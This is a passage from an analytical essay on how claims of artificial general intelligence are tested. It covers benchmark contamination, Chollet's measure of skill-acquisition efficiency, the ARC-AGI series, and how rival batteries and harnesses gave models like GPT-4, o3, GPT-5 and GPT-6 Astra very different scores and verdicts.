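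Singh and colleagues recommend barring developers from withdrawing scores and limiting how many private versions they can test. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and so had an interest in these changes. They disclose this, and readers can assess the experiment with identical copies without trusting their motives.

### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

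Developers can concentrate their research on the listed skills without any leak or misleading report. If a battery includes chess, a developer can build an excellent chess program, and its chess score will be accurate. But that score is not evidence that the program can do much else.

Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can make a system skilled at any known task by building in their own knowledge or by giving it huge amounts of practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so playing it well is evidence that a person can learn, but it is not evidence that a machine can learn if programmers supplied its strategy.

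Practice can also make a system look more general than it is. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet points out that even a lookup table can master a game through practice. It stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations, then uses the one stored for the situation most like the current one.

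He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

to the system's intelligence. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, *experience* is what it gets from practice, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond what the system and its developer prepared for.

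Suppose two systems become equally good at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 2,000. If each started with knowledge worth 10 games, the first is 67 times as efficient. But if earlier training on similar games had given the first system knowledge worth 5,000 games, the second would be 2.5 times as efficient, assuming the same difficulty for both.

Evaluators can rarely measure prior knowledge this precisely, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. This is a serious obstacle for language models, whose training data cover much of the internet. The designer still has to choose the tasks and their weights. Efficiency also isn't always what matters, and Chollet accepts that a plain skill test is right when the task itself is the goal. For example, an employer who only wants invoices processed has no reason to mind if the system practised on a million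 of them.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet followed these principles in building a test now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no prior knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, goals, counting and geometry. Every puzzle is different, so knowing the answer to one shouldn't help much with another.

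| Version | Released | Main change | Early AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Original grid puzzles | 20%, best entry in 2020 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Several interacting rules, less open to brute force | 3%, o3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Interactive games without instructions | Below 1% |

The first version went unbeaten for about five years, even though it was vulnerable to the kind of shortcut it was supposed to prevent. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020, 49% of the hidden tasks had each been solved by at least one team, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of possible rules. Four competitions also reused the same 100 hidden tasks and disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores. Each score reveals very little, but a team that keeps the changes that raise its score will gradually adapt its program to those tasks.

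In December 2024, an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1. With far more computing power, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task, it scored 88%. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. It also scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues consider scores below 5% too low to mean much.

o3's fall from 53% on the first version to 3% on the second shows that its success didn't carry over, but the reason is unclear. o3 may have learned habits that suited the old puzzles, or it may have been unable to handle several rules at once. The new puzzles were also harder for people, who took 2.7 minutes on average and succeeded in 75% of their attempts. Two people had scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden tasks, but they may have been unusually good at puzzles. Testing o3 on new puzzles as easy as the first version's would have helped to separate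 these explanations.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much sooner. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the tests, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% with a custom harness that repeatedly checked and revised its answers.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suspect that training on similar puzzles helped models score higher. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor its colours. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 knew the public format, but it doesn't show that the model had seen any secret puzzles. The organisers can't tell whether any such training was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

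*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this training could work. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the answers automatically and learns from the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. If the secret puzzles closely resemble the public ones, the model will have practised for them without seeing them. Chollet had originally wanted tasks that were hard to mass-produce, but *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) already listed public tools for generating them.

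The third version replaces puzzles with simple turn-based games that the system has to figure out by playing. It compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so blind trial and error scores badly. Designers also check whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games are probably too similar.

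Counting actions is a sensible way to measure learning during the test, but it doesn't account for practice beforehand. A developer could train a system on a million invented games so that it needs fewer actions in the real ones. The score would then combine efficient learning with prior practice, the two things Chollet wanted to separate. Scores on the test also started low but soon rose. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

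### What each defence costs

No single defence covers all of these problems.

| Defence | What it helps prevent | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tasks | Test tasks in training data | Developers can imitate public examples | Outsiders can't look for errors |
| Fresh tasks | Contamination and gradual adaptation | Difficulty may change | Writing and checking new tasks |
| Reworded tasks | Memorised wording | The solution may still be familiar | Checking that the meaning hasn't changed |
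| Outside administration | Hidden failures and selective reporting | The tester may grant favours | Fees and secure access to the system |
| Random draw after freezing the model | Tuning for particular tasks | Developers can train for the whole pool | A much larger pool of tasks |

It is hard to keep tasks secret from the developer of a commercial model, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers. ARC-AGI's "semi-private" tasks have this weakness, and its organisers keep another set fully private. An outside laboratory could run the model on its own computers instead, but the developer would have to trust the laboratory with the model.

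Fresh tasks can be expensive even when they are small puzzles. To test candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2, the organisers ran 515 individual sessions with people and paid $115 to $150 for each, plus $5 for each success. The basic payments alone total between $59,000 and $77,000. Rewording old tasks is cheaper and can expose simple memorisation, but a system that a developer has trained on many variants may solve another easily.

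Having an outside tester run the battery helps only if the tester follows strict rules. Chatbot Arena was independent of the companies it ranked, yet it let some of them hide results. A tester should register every attempt, publish all the scores that count and limit practice runs.

In a random draw, the developer fixes the model and its harness before the tester picks the tasks by public lottery. With a pool of 2,000 secret tasks and 200 per test, the tester could publish each set afterwards and run ten tests before needing more. If a system can do half the tasks in the pool, its score on each draw has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Two equally capable systems tested on different draws could easily differ by 5 points, so the tester should also run a few older models on every draw to adjust for difficulty.

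### Secret tasks and public scrutiny

Publishing tasks makes contamination more likely, but it also lets other people find mistakes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who independently audited the whole benchmark, estimates that 15% to 24% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are unsolvable. Nobody outside the project could have done this audit if the tasks were secret. A broken secret task could lower scores for years while people assumed it was just hard.

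Secrecy also raises the question of who has access. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The funding became public only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open.

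Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. The released o3 scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test in April 2025, lower than OpenAI's original score. This isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version on a different selection of problems, probably with more computing. Still, outsiders had no good way to confirm that the original score was fair, and a verbal promise from the company being tested is weak protection.

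Holding back some solutions from the funder is a better safeguard, and Epoch AI arranged to do this for about 50 problems. But a set that small can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves 40% of 240 problems whose solutions the funder has seen and 30% of 50 others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

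A designer can open a secret battery to more scrutiny without helping developers train for it. The designer can publish sample tasks, let independent experts inspect the secret ones, and release each set once it is no longer in use. From the start, the designer should also make public the names of the funders and of everyone with access to the secret tasks.

### When training for the test might be enough

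If a battery covers enough of what people do, a system that learns to pass it may become general in the process. Similarly, a medical student who studies for a good exam learns medicine, and we don't dismiss the result because the student knew the syllabus. If the battery contained nearly every task in the economy, it would hardly matter that developers had trained for all of them.

Some evidence for this view comes from ARC-AGI's history. Its organisers suspect that training on similar puzzles raised scores, but they also credit reasoning models with a real advance in handling unfamiliar problems, which they say made AI coding tools much more useful too. But Singh and colleagues' Arena training doubled a model's win rate on one test with limited benefits elsewhere, and o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 didn't carry over to the next version. These cases all involve narrow tests, so they can't show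 what training for a very broad battery would do.

A designer could test this by choosing 50 kinds of task, announcing 40 picked at random and keeping the other 10 secret. The random split makes the two groups similar in difficulty and relevance on average. In the invented results below, the system improves by 40 points on the announced kinds in both cases.

| | Announced kinds | Secret kinds |
|---|---|---|
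| Before training | 50% | 48% |
| After training, if the gain is narrow | 90% | 52% |
| After training, if the gain is general | 90% | 84% |

In the narrow case, only a tenth of the improvement carries over, compared with nine-tenths in the general case. The secret tasks have to be different kinds of work from the announced ones, because narrow practice would also raise scores on new examples of the announced kinds. The designer should also measure how much instruction and practice the system needs on the secret kinds, since Chollet's argument is about learning as well as the final score. Another check is whether employers accept more of the system's work. If they don't, even though test scores rise by 40 points, the training has probably improved little besides the scores.

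ARC-AGI's designers deliberately choose tasks that are hard for AI, so low scores on each new version are much weaker evidence that earlier gains were narrow than they would be if the designers chose tasks without looking at any AI results. For a fairer comparison, they could choose new tasks this way and give them to a series of models finished before the tasks were announced. If each model did better than the last, training for the new test couldn't be the reason.

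## How the same models were ranked by rival batteries

Testers usually differ on more than one of these choices, such as the tasks, the people they compare the model with and the harness they run it in, so the same model can receive verdicts that seem impossible to reconcile. The records of GPT-4, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are detailed enough to work out where most of the disagreement came from.

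### GPT-4

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early, text-only version of GPT-4. They worried that the model had seen the standard benchmarks in training, so they invented their own tasks in mathematics, coding, law, medicine and psychology. They asked it to write a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes, to write code that draws a unicorn, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI.

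Inventing tasks is a sensible defence against contamination, but the Microsoft team had no fixed list, no pass mark and no group of people attempting the same tasks, and they admitted that their approach was informal. Examples like the rhyming proof show that a model can do impressive things in many fields, but readers can't tell from them how often it would fail at similar requests. The team also reported serious weaknesses in planning ahead and in learning from experience. Either weakness would have disqualified GPT-4 from counting as general under a rule that required both abilities.

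That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University dropped the word "incomplete" in their essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains that they relied on the many things language models could do without direct training. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. On his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to an open-ended range of other tasks. People's other abilities don't depend on language in this way, since some people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that a language model has no clean division between its language and its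 reasoning.

"Levels of AGI" rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 "Emerging AGI", its lowest tier. This sounds harsher than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's verdict mainly because the two used different thresholds. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay required breadth and hardly any minimum performance, which is roughly the standard for the Emerging tier. "Levels of AGI" also had higher tiers, which it did not give ChatGPT.

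A month later, GPT-4 scored 15% on GAIA, a test for AI assistants by Grégoire Mialon and colleagues, even with a person choosing suitable plug-ins for it. People scored 92%. The test's 466 questions are tedious for people but not especially difficult. One is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. Each question has a short answer that software can check, but finding it can take several steps of searching, reading files and calculating. Mialon and colleagues argue that AGI depends on a system being as robust as the average person on questions like these.

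Most of the gap between the "Sparks" and GAIA results comes from the choice of tasks. "Sparks" mostly asked for answers that GPT-4 could compose from what it already knew, whereas GAIA's questions require a chain of correct actions in the outside world. GAIA also included a human score, which showed that 15% was bad. Clumsy early plug-ins may also have caused some of the failures.

*A Definition of AGI*, published two years after GAIA, gave GPT-4 a score of 27%. Part of that low total comes from zeros for seeing and hearing, but dropping those two domains would raise the score only to 34% (27 of the remaining 80 points), so including them isn't the main reason the result differs from that of "Sparks". GPT-4 also scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and for storing new memories. "Sparks" had noted related weaknesses but subtracted nothing for them.

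### o3 and GPT-5

When the unreleased version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with more computing power, Chollet called this a breakthrough but said that he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked the released version a great many questions and wrote that he thought it was AGI, though it had scored lower on ARC-AGI-1 than the unreleased version. He judged it by his own questions and his own idea of what AGI should feel like.

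Other researchers doubt that the puzzles test generality. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says "There's nothing about ARC that's general." Hernández-Orallo suggests that the test may mainly assess whether a model can recognise images, since earlier language models did well on similar problems when someone described the grids in words. He could be right even though models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, because they still have to pick out the shapes.

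The computing budget also matters. Chollet put the cost of o3 at about $30 per task in its efficient mode and $3,000 in its expensive mode, which the later ARC-AGI-2 paper put at $20,000. Majumdar's formula defines generality within a budget, so the scores of 76% in the efficient mode and 88% in the expensive one measure different things. Anyone who quotes the higher score should also give its cost.

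GPT-5 has scores from a wider range of batteries. The table lists them alongside the verdicts on the earlier models. "No tier" means that the battery's developers reported a result without assigning a named level.

| Model version | Battery and universe | Score | Human reference | Verdict of the test's authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4, text only | "Sparks": invented tasks in many fields | No total | No matched group | Early, incomplete AGI |
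| Language models of 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: anything a user can ask for | No total | No matched group | AGI has arrived |
| ChatGPT, September 2023 | "Levels of AGI": most cognitive tasks, no fixed list | No total | Unskilled and skilled adults | Emerging AGI |
| GPT-4 with plug-ins | GAIA: questions for an assistant | 15% | 92% | No tier |
| GPT-4 | *A Definition of AGI*: ten mental domains | 27% | Well-educated adult | Short of AGI, no tier |
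| o3, unreleased version | ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles | 76% and 88% | 97% and 98% (two people) | Not AGI |
| o3, released version | ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles | 3% | 75% of attempts | No tier |
| GPT-5 | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | 66% and 10% | As above | No tier |
| GPT-5 | *A Definition of AGI* | 57% | Well-educated adult | Short of AGI, no tier |
| GPT-5 | GDPval: office tasks from 44 occupations | 39% | A professional's work on each task | No tier |
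| GPT-5 | Remote Labor Index: freelance projects | 1.7% | The freelancer's finished work | No tier |
| GPT-5 | METR's time horizon: mostly software tasks | 2 h 17 min, later 3 h 34 min | Skilled people new to the project | No tier |

GPT-5's percentages aren't on the same scale. The 57% is a share of points, the 39% is a share of comparisons won or tied, and the 1.7% is a share of whole projects that a client would accept. A system could improve on all three and still have a large gap between the first and the last. Some differences have a single clear cause. The two time horizons differ because they come from different versions of METR's task suite, and the drop from 66% to 10% comes from replacing one set of puzzles with a harder one.

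The order of two models can depend on the battery. Experts preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to GPT-5's on GDPval, which tests office work, but METR measured a longer time horizon for GPT-5 on mostly software tasks.

Nearly all the verdicts that give a model a label are in the rows without a total. Teams that counted something usually reported only the number, so whoever cites them chooses the label.

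### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That day ARC Prize published two scores for it on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

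| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra does better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, it does worse at low effort than at none, so more reasoning does not reliably help there.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like improvement was therefore 55 points instead of 92, which is still enormous.

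The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The adapter is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking on the previous move. ARC Prize now reports results from both, but it says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, so its own test of generality is the stricter one.

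The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because it leaves out people who gave up. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Suppose ten people try a level. Six finish, in 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 actions, and four give up. The baseline is 25 actions, and a system that takes 25 has done better than seven of the ten. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. If many people gave up on some levels, that result understates how well Astra did against a typical member of the public.

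ARC Prize nevertheless refused to describe Astra as AGI. This is consistent with what it said when it launched the test, that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### The people who said AGI had arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says that people define AGI differently, and that OpenAI once expected a single moment when everyone would agree it had arrived, but that moment never came. He cares whether a system can learn from its user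 and adapt, and considers it a detail whether its memories are stored in the model or in a scratchpad.

In some batteries, where a model keeps its memories can change its score a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for memories kept in external notes, while Brockman would presumably give full marks if the notes worked. They could agree on everything Astra does and still score it 10 points apart.

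Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived." Fortune (2026) reports that in March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI had been achieved. He noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep that value. This battery has only one task, and a single lucky success among thousands of AI-run start-ups would be enough to pass it. If AGI existed by March, a model released in September can't have brought it about, so Huang must have changed his test or changed his mind about the March claim. His September post doesn't include a test to compare with the first.

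Nvidia has a large financial stake in the claim that AGI has arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that the company invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026). He plainly does, which is a reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

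OpenAI's official posts listed benchmarks and didn't use the term AGI. According to Information Age, Altman was asked about AGI before the launch and called it an "irrelevant marketing term", but suggested it was "sort of" here anyway. In the same article, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If he is right, Astra fails Legg's test, which requires every ordinary task, but it could still pass a test that requires most of them.

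### Forrester's tier and the AGI Society's comparison

In August 2025, the research firm Forrester defined AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It described four stages, starting with "competent". Forrester later placed Astra in that first stage in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Forrester published its criteria a year before Astra existed, so it could not have fitted them to the model. But the criteria are loose. A system in the first stage acts "within a specific domain under close supervision", which seems to contradict the definition's requirement that a system act autonomously across domains. The three criteria also have no numerical pass marks. Forrester judges that Astra only just meets the learning criterion, because what it learns disappears at the end of a session,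 and calls collaboration the "thin leg". Another analyst could conclude from the same facts that Astra falls just short.

The evidence for tool-building also comes from a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra run code. Forrester mentions the Python libraries that Astra wrote during the games in the same sentence as its 62.7%, but ARC Prize saw Astra build them in PRO-LONG, so they aren't part of that result. ARC Prize also warns that the human players had no such help. The libraries are still evidence that Astra can make tools when it has somewhere to run them.

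Forrester's "competent" is also easy to confuse with the "Competent" tier in "Levels of AGI", which requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system could easily meet Forrester's standard and fall far short of the other, so a quoted tier is ambiguous without the name of its scheme.

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include the Turing test, Wozniak's coffee test, and the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, where success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The paper separates results for Astra, results for earlier models, estimates, and abilities that nobody seems to have tested. According to the Spanish-language trade site Diario TI, the society concluded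 that the published evidence doesn't yet justify saying that Astra has reached AGI.

Keeping different models' results separate matters because a company can easily credit one model with another's success. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The result may reveal a lot about OpenAI's research, but Astra shouldn't get credit for the discovery.

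Forrester and the AGI Society therefore disagree mostly about the threshold and how to treat missing tests. Forrester asked whether Astra met three low thresholds, while the society asked whether the evidence covered the many things people have meant by AGI. Forrester complains that critics keep raising the threshold towards superintelligence, and that complaint is fair for the ten tasks, which include writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. A system that passes eight of the ten must pass at least one of those three, which very few people could do.

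### Rankings that changed after the launch

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 16 capability results for both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra leads on 14. One of the two it loses is version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

Artificial Analysis later replaced the battery. On version 5, Astra scores 57 and Fable 5.1 scores 49, according to the gaps reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Astra went from 4.5 points behind to 8 points ahead, although neither model had changed. The new mix of tests is the most likely cause, but a change in the settings may have contributed.

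Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra fell in the rankings of GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis' version of the workplace test, and did worse than Sol at reasoning over long documents. These findings and OpenAI's results can all be true, though the article treats them as contradictory. OpenAI's long-document test requires a model to retrieve the right item from a very long conversation, and at the greatest length Astra scored 96.3% to Sol's 73.8%. A model can get better at finding a passage and worse at reasoning about it, and a battery that labels both abilities "long context" will hide the difference.

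The results on hallucination differ far more. Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test and 51% on Artificial Analysis' test, though Astra did much better than Sol on both. *A Definition of AGI* gives a model full marks for avoiding hallucinations if its rate is below 5% on a specific set of questions. Neither test uses that set, but if a grader substituted one of them for it, Astra would earn full marks with OpenAI's test and not with Artificial Analysis'.

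Live Science also reports complaints from two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, that OpenAI kept revising its published figures. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.9% at launch. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, for maximum and high effort. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort setting, so the change fits that rule. The rule still gives a slightly flattering picture, because users have to pick a setting before knowing which will do best.

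OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that a fallback model had handled. If Fable scored 60% on the 113, its score on all 122 could be between 56% and 63%, which would put GPT-6.2 Astra's lead between 2.5 and 10 points. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, the model to which the September verdicts apply.

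### Could any person pass?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long maintained that human intelligence is specialised and that calling it "general" makes no sense. A test designer can turn this view into an objection to every broad battery. No individual would pass a battery that covered everything people can do, so failing it can't show that a machine lacks generality.

Suppose a nurse matches professionals on half of GDPval's nursing tasks and on 5% of the tasks in each of the other 43 occupations. Her overall score would be 6%. GPT-5 scored 39%, but nobody would conclude that it is more than six times as general as she is.

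Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A general system only has to be able to learn almost anything, given enough time and material. The nurse could still become an accountant or an editor with a few years' training, so on this view her 6% measures what she happens to have studied.

Under this reply, humans still count as general, but a battery should measure something different. If people are general because they can learn, a tester should give people and machines the same unfamiliar job and the same training, then compare their progress. ARC-AGI-3 does this on a small scale, with games that take minutes. An equivalent test for accountancy would take months, and testing the human participants alone would be very expensive.

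LeCun's objection also does not apply to claims about work. OpenAI's charter compares systems with "humans" in the plural, and an economy contains nurses, accountants and editors. A panel of specialists is the right comparison for a claim that AI can outperform people at most paid work, even though no member could do the others' jobs. It is an unfairly strong comparison for a claim that a system is as general as a person.

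### Auditing the claim that OpenAI has reached AGI

Brockman's statement is a good one to audit because OpenAI has published a definition to check it against. The AGI Society found no particular definition in what he said, while The Next Web reports that he used one of the company's phrases, "generally smarter than humans". That phrase is hard to test. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks in Information Age which humans OpenAI means, at what, and with which tools. The definition in OpenAI's charter is more specific because it is about economically valuable work. The table compares the evidence in OpenAI's launch post with that definition, following the order of the designer's choices.

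| Choice | What the launch post contains | What the charter's definition needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task universe | Coding, computer use, science, security, office work | All economically valuable work |
| Unit | Separate tasks, some with partial credit | Whole jobs, because the systems must be "highly autonomous" |
| Sample | Benchmarks OpenAI selected, including internal ones | A sample of work weighted by pay |
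| Physical work | None | Enough to represent its share of pay |
| Long or open-ended projects | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; two new results about prime numbers | Success rates that count failed attempts |
| Rare, high-stakes tasks | Mostly the best score at any effort setting | Repeated attempts, with severe failures listed |
| Threshold and human reference | Scores of other models; a human baseline only for ARC-AGI-3 | Scores of people doing the same work |
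| Training for the test | 100% on older security tasks, 39% on fresh ones | Fresh tasks in every field |

OpenAI wrote the fresh security tasks itself, using flaws from the previous three months, because it was concerned that models had seen the older ones. Sol's score fell too, from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new tasks may be harder, so the drops don't prove that either model had memorised the old answers, but they do show that a perfect score on a public battery predicts little about how a model will do on new work of the same kind.

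The three ways of classifying US occupations put physical work at 24%, 40% or 53% of wages, and a system that runs only on computers does none of it. To do more than half of all paid work, measured by wages, such a system would have to do at least 66% of the digital work under the first classification and 83% under the second. Under the third, it would fall short of half even if it did all the digital work.

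Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business tasks that span several applications, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. These are the tests closest to office work, but none of them measures a share of the economy's digital work, so the scores can't be compared directly with 66%. They also don't show whether people would do better. The claim is therefore unproven by the charter's definition. Anyone who wants to defend it has to choose the first or second classification, then test Astra and professionals on the same digital jobs, weighted by pay.

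The evidence already supports the narrower claim that GPT-6 Astra, with its provider's memory features switched on, learns unfamiliar turn-based games in fewer moves than the typical person who finishes them.
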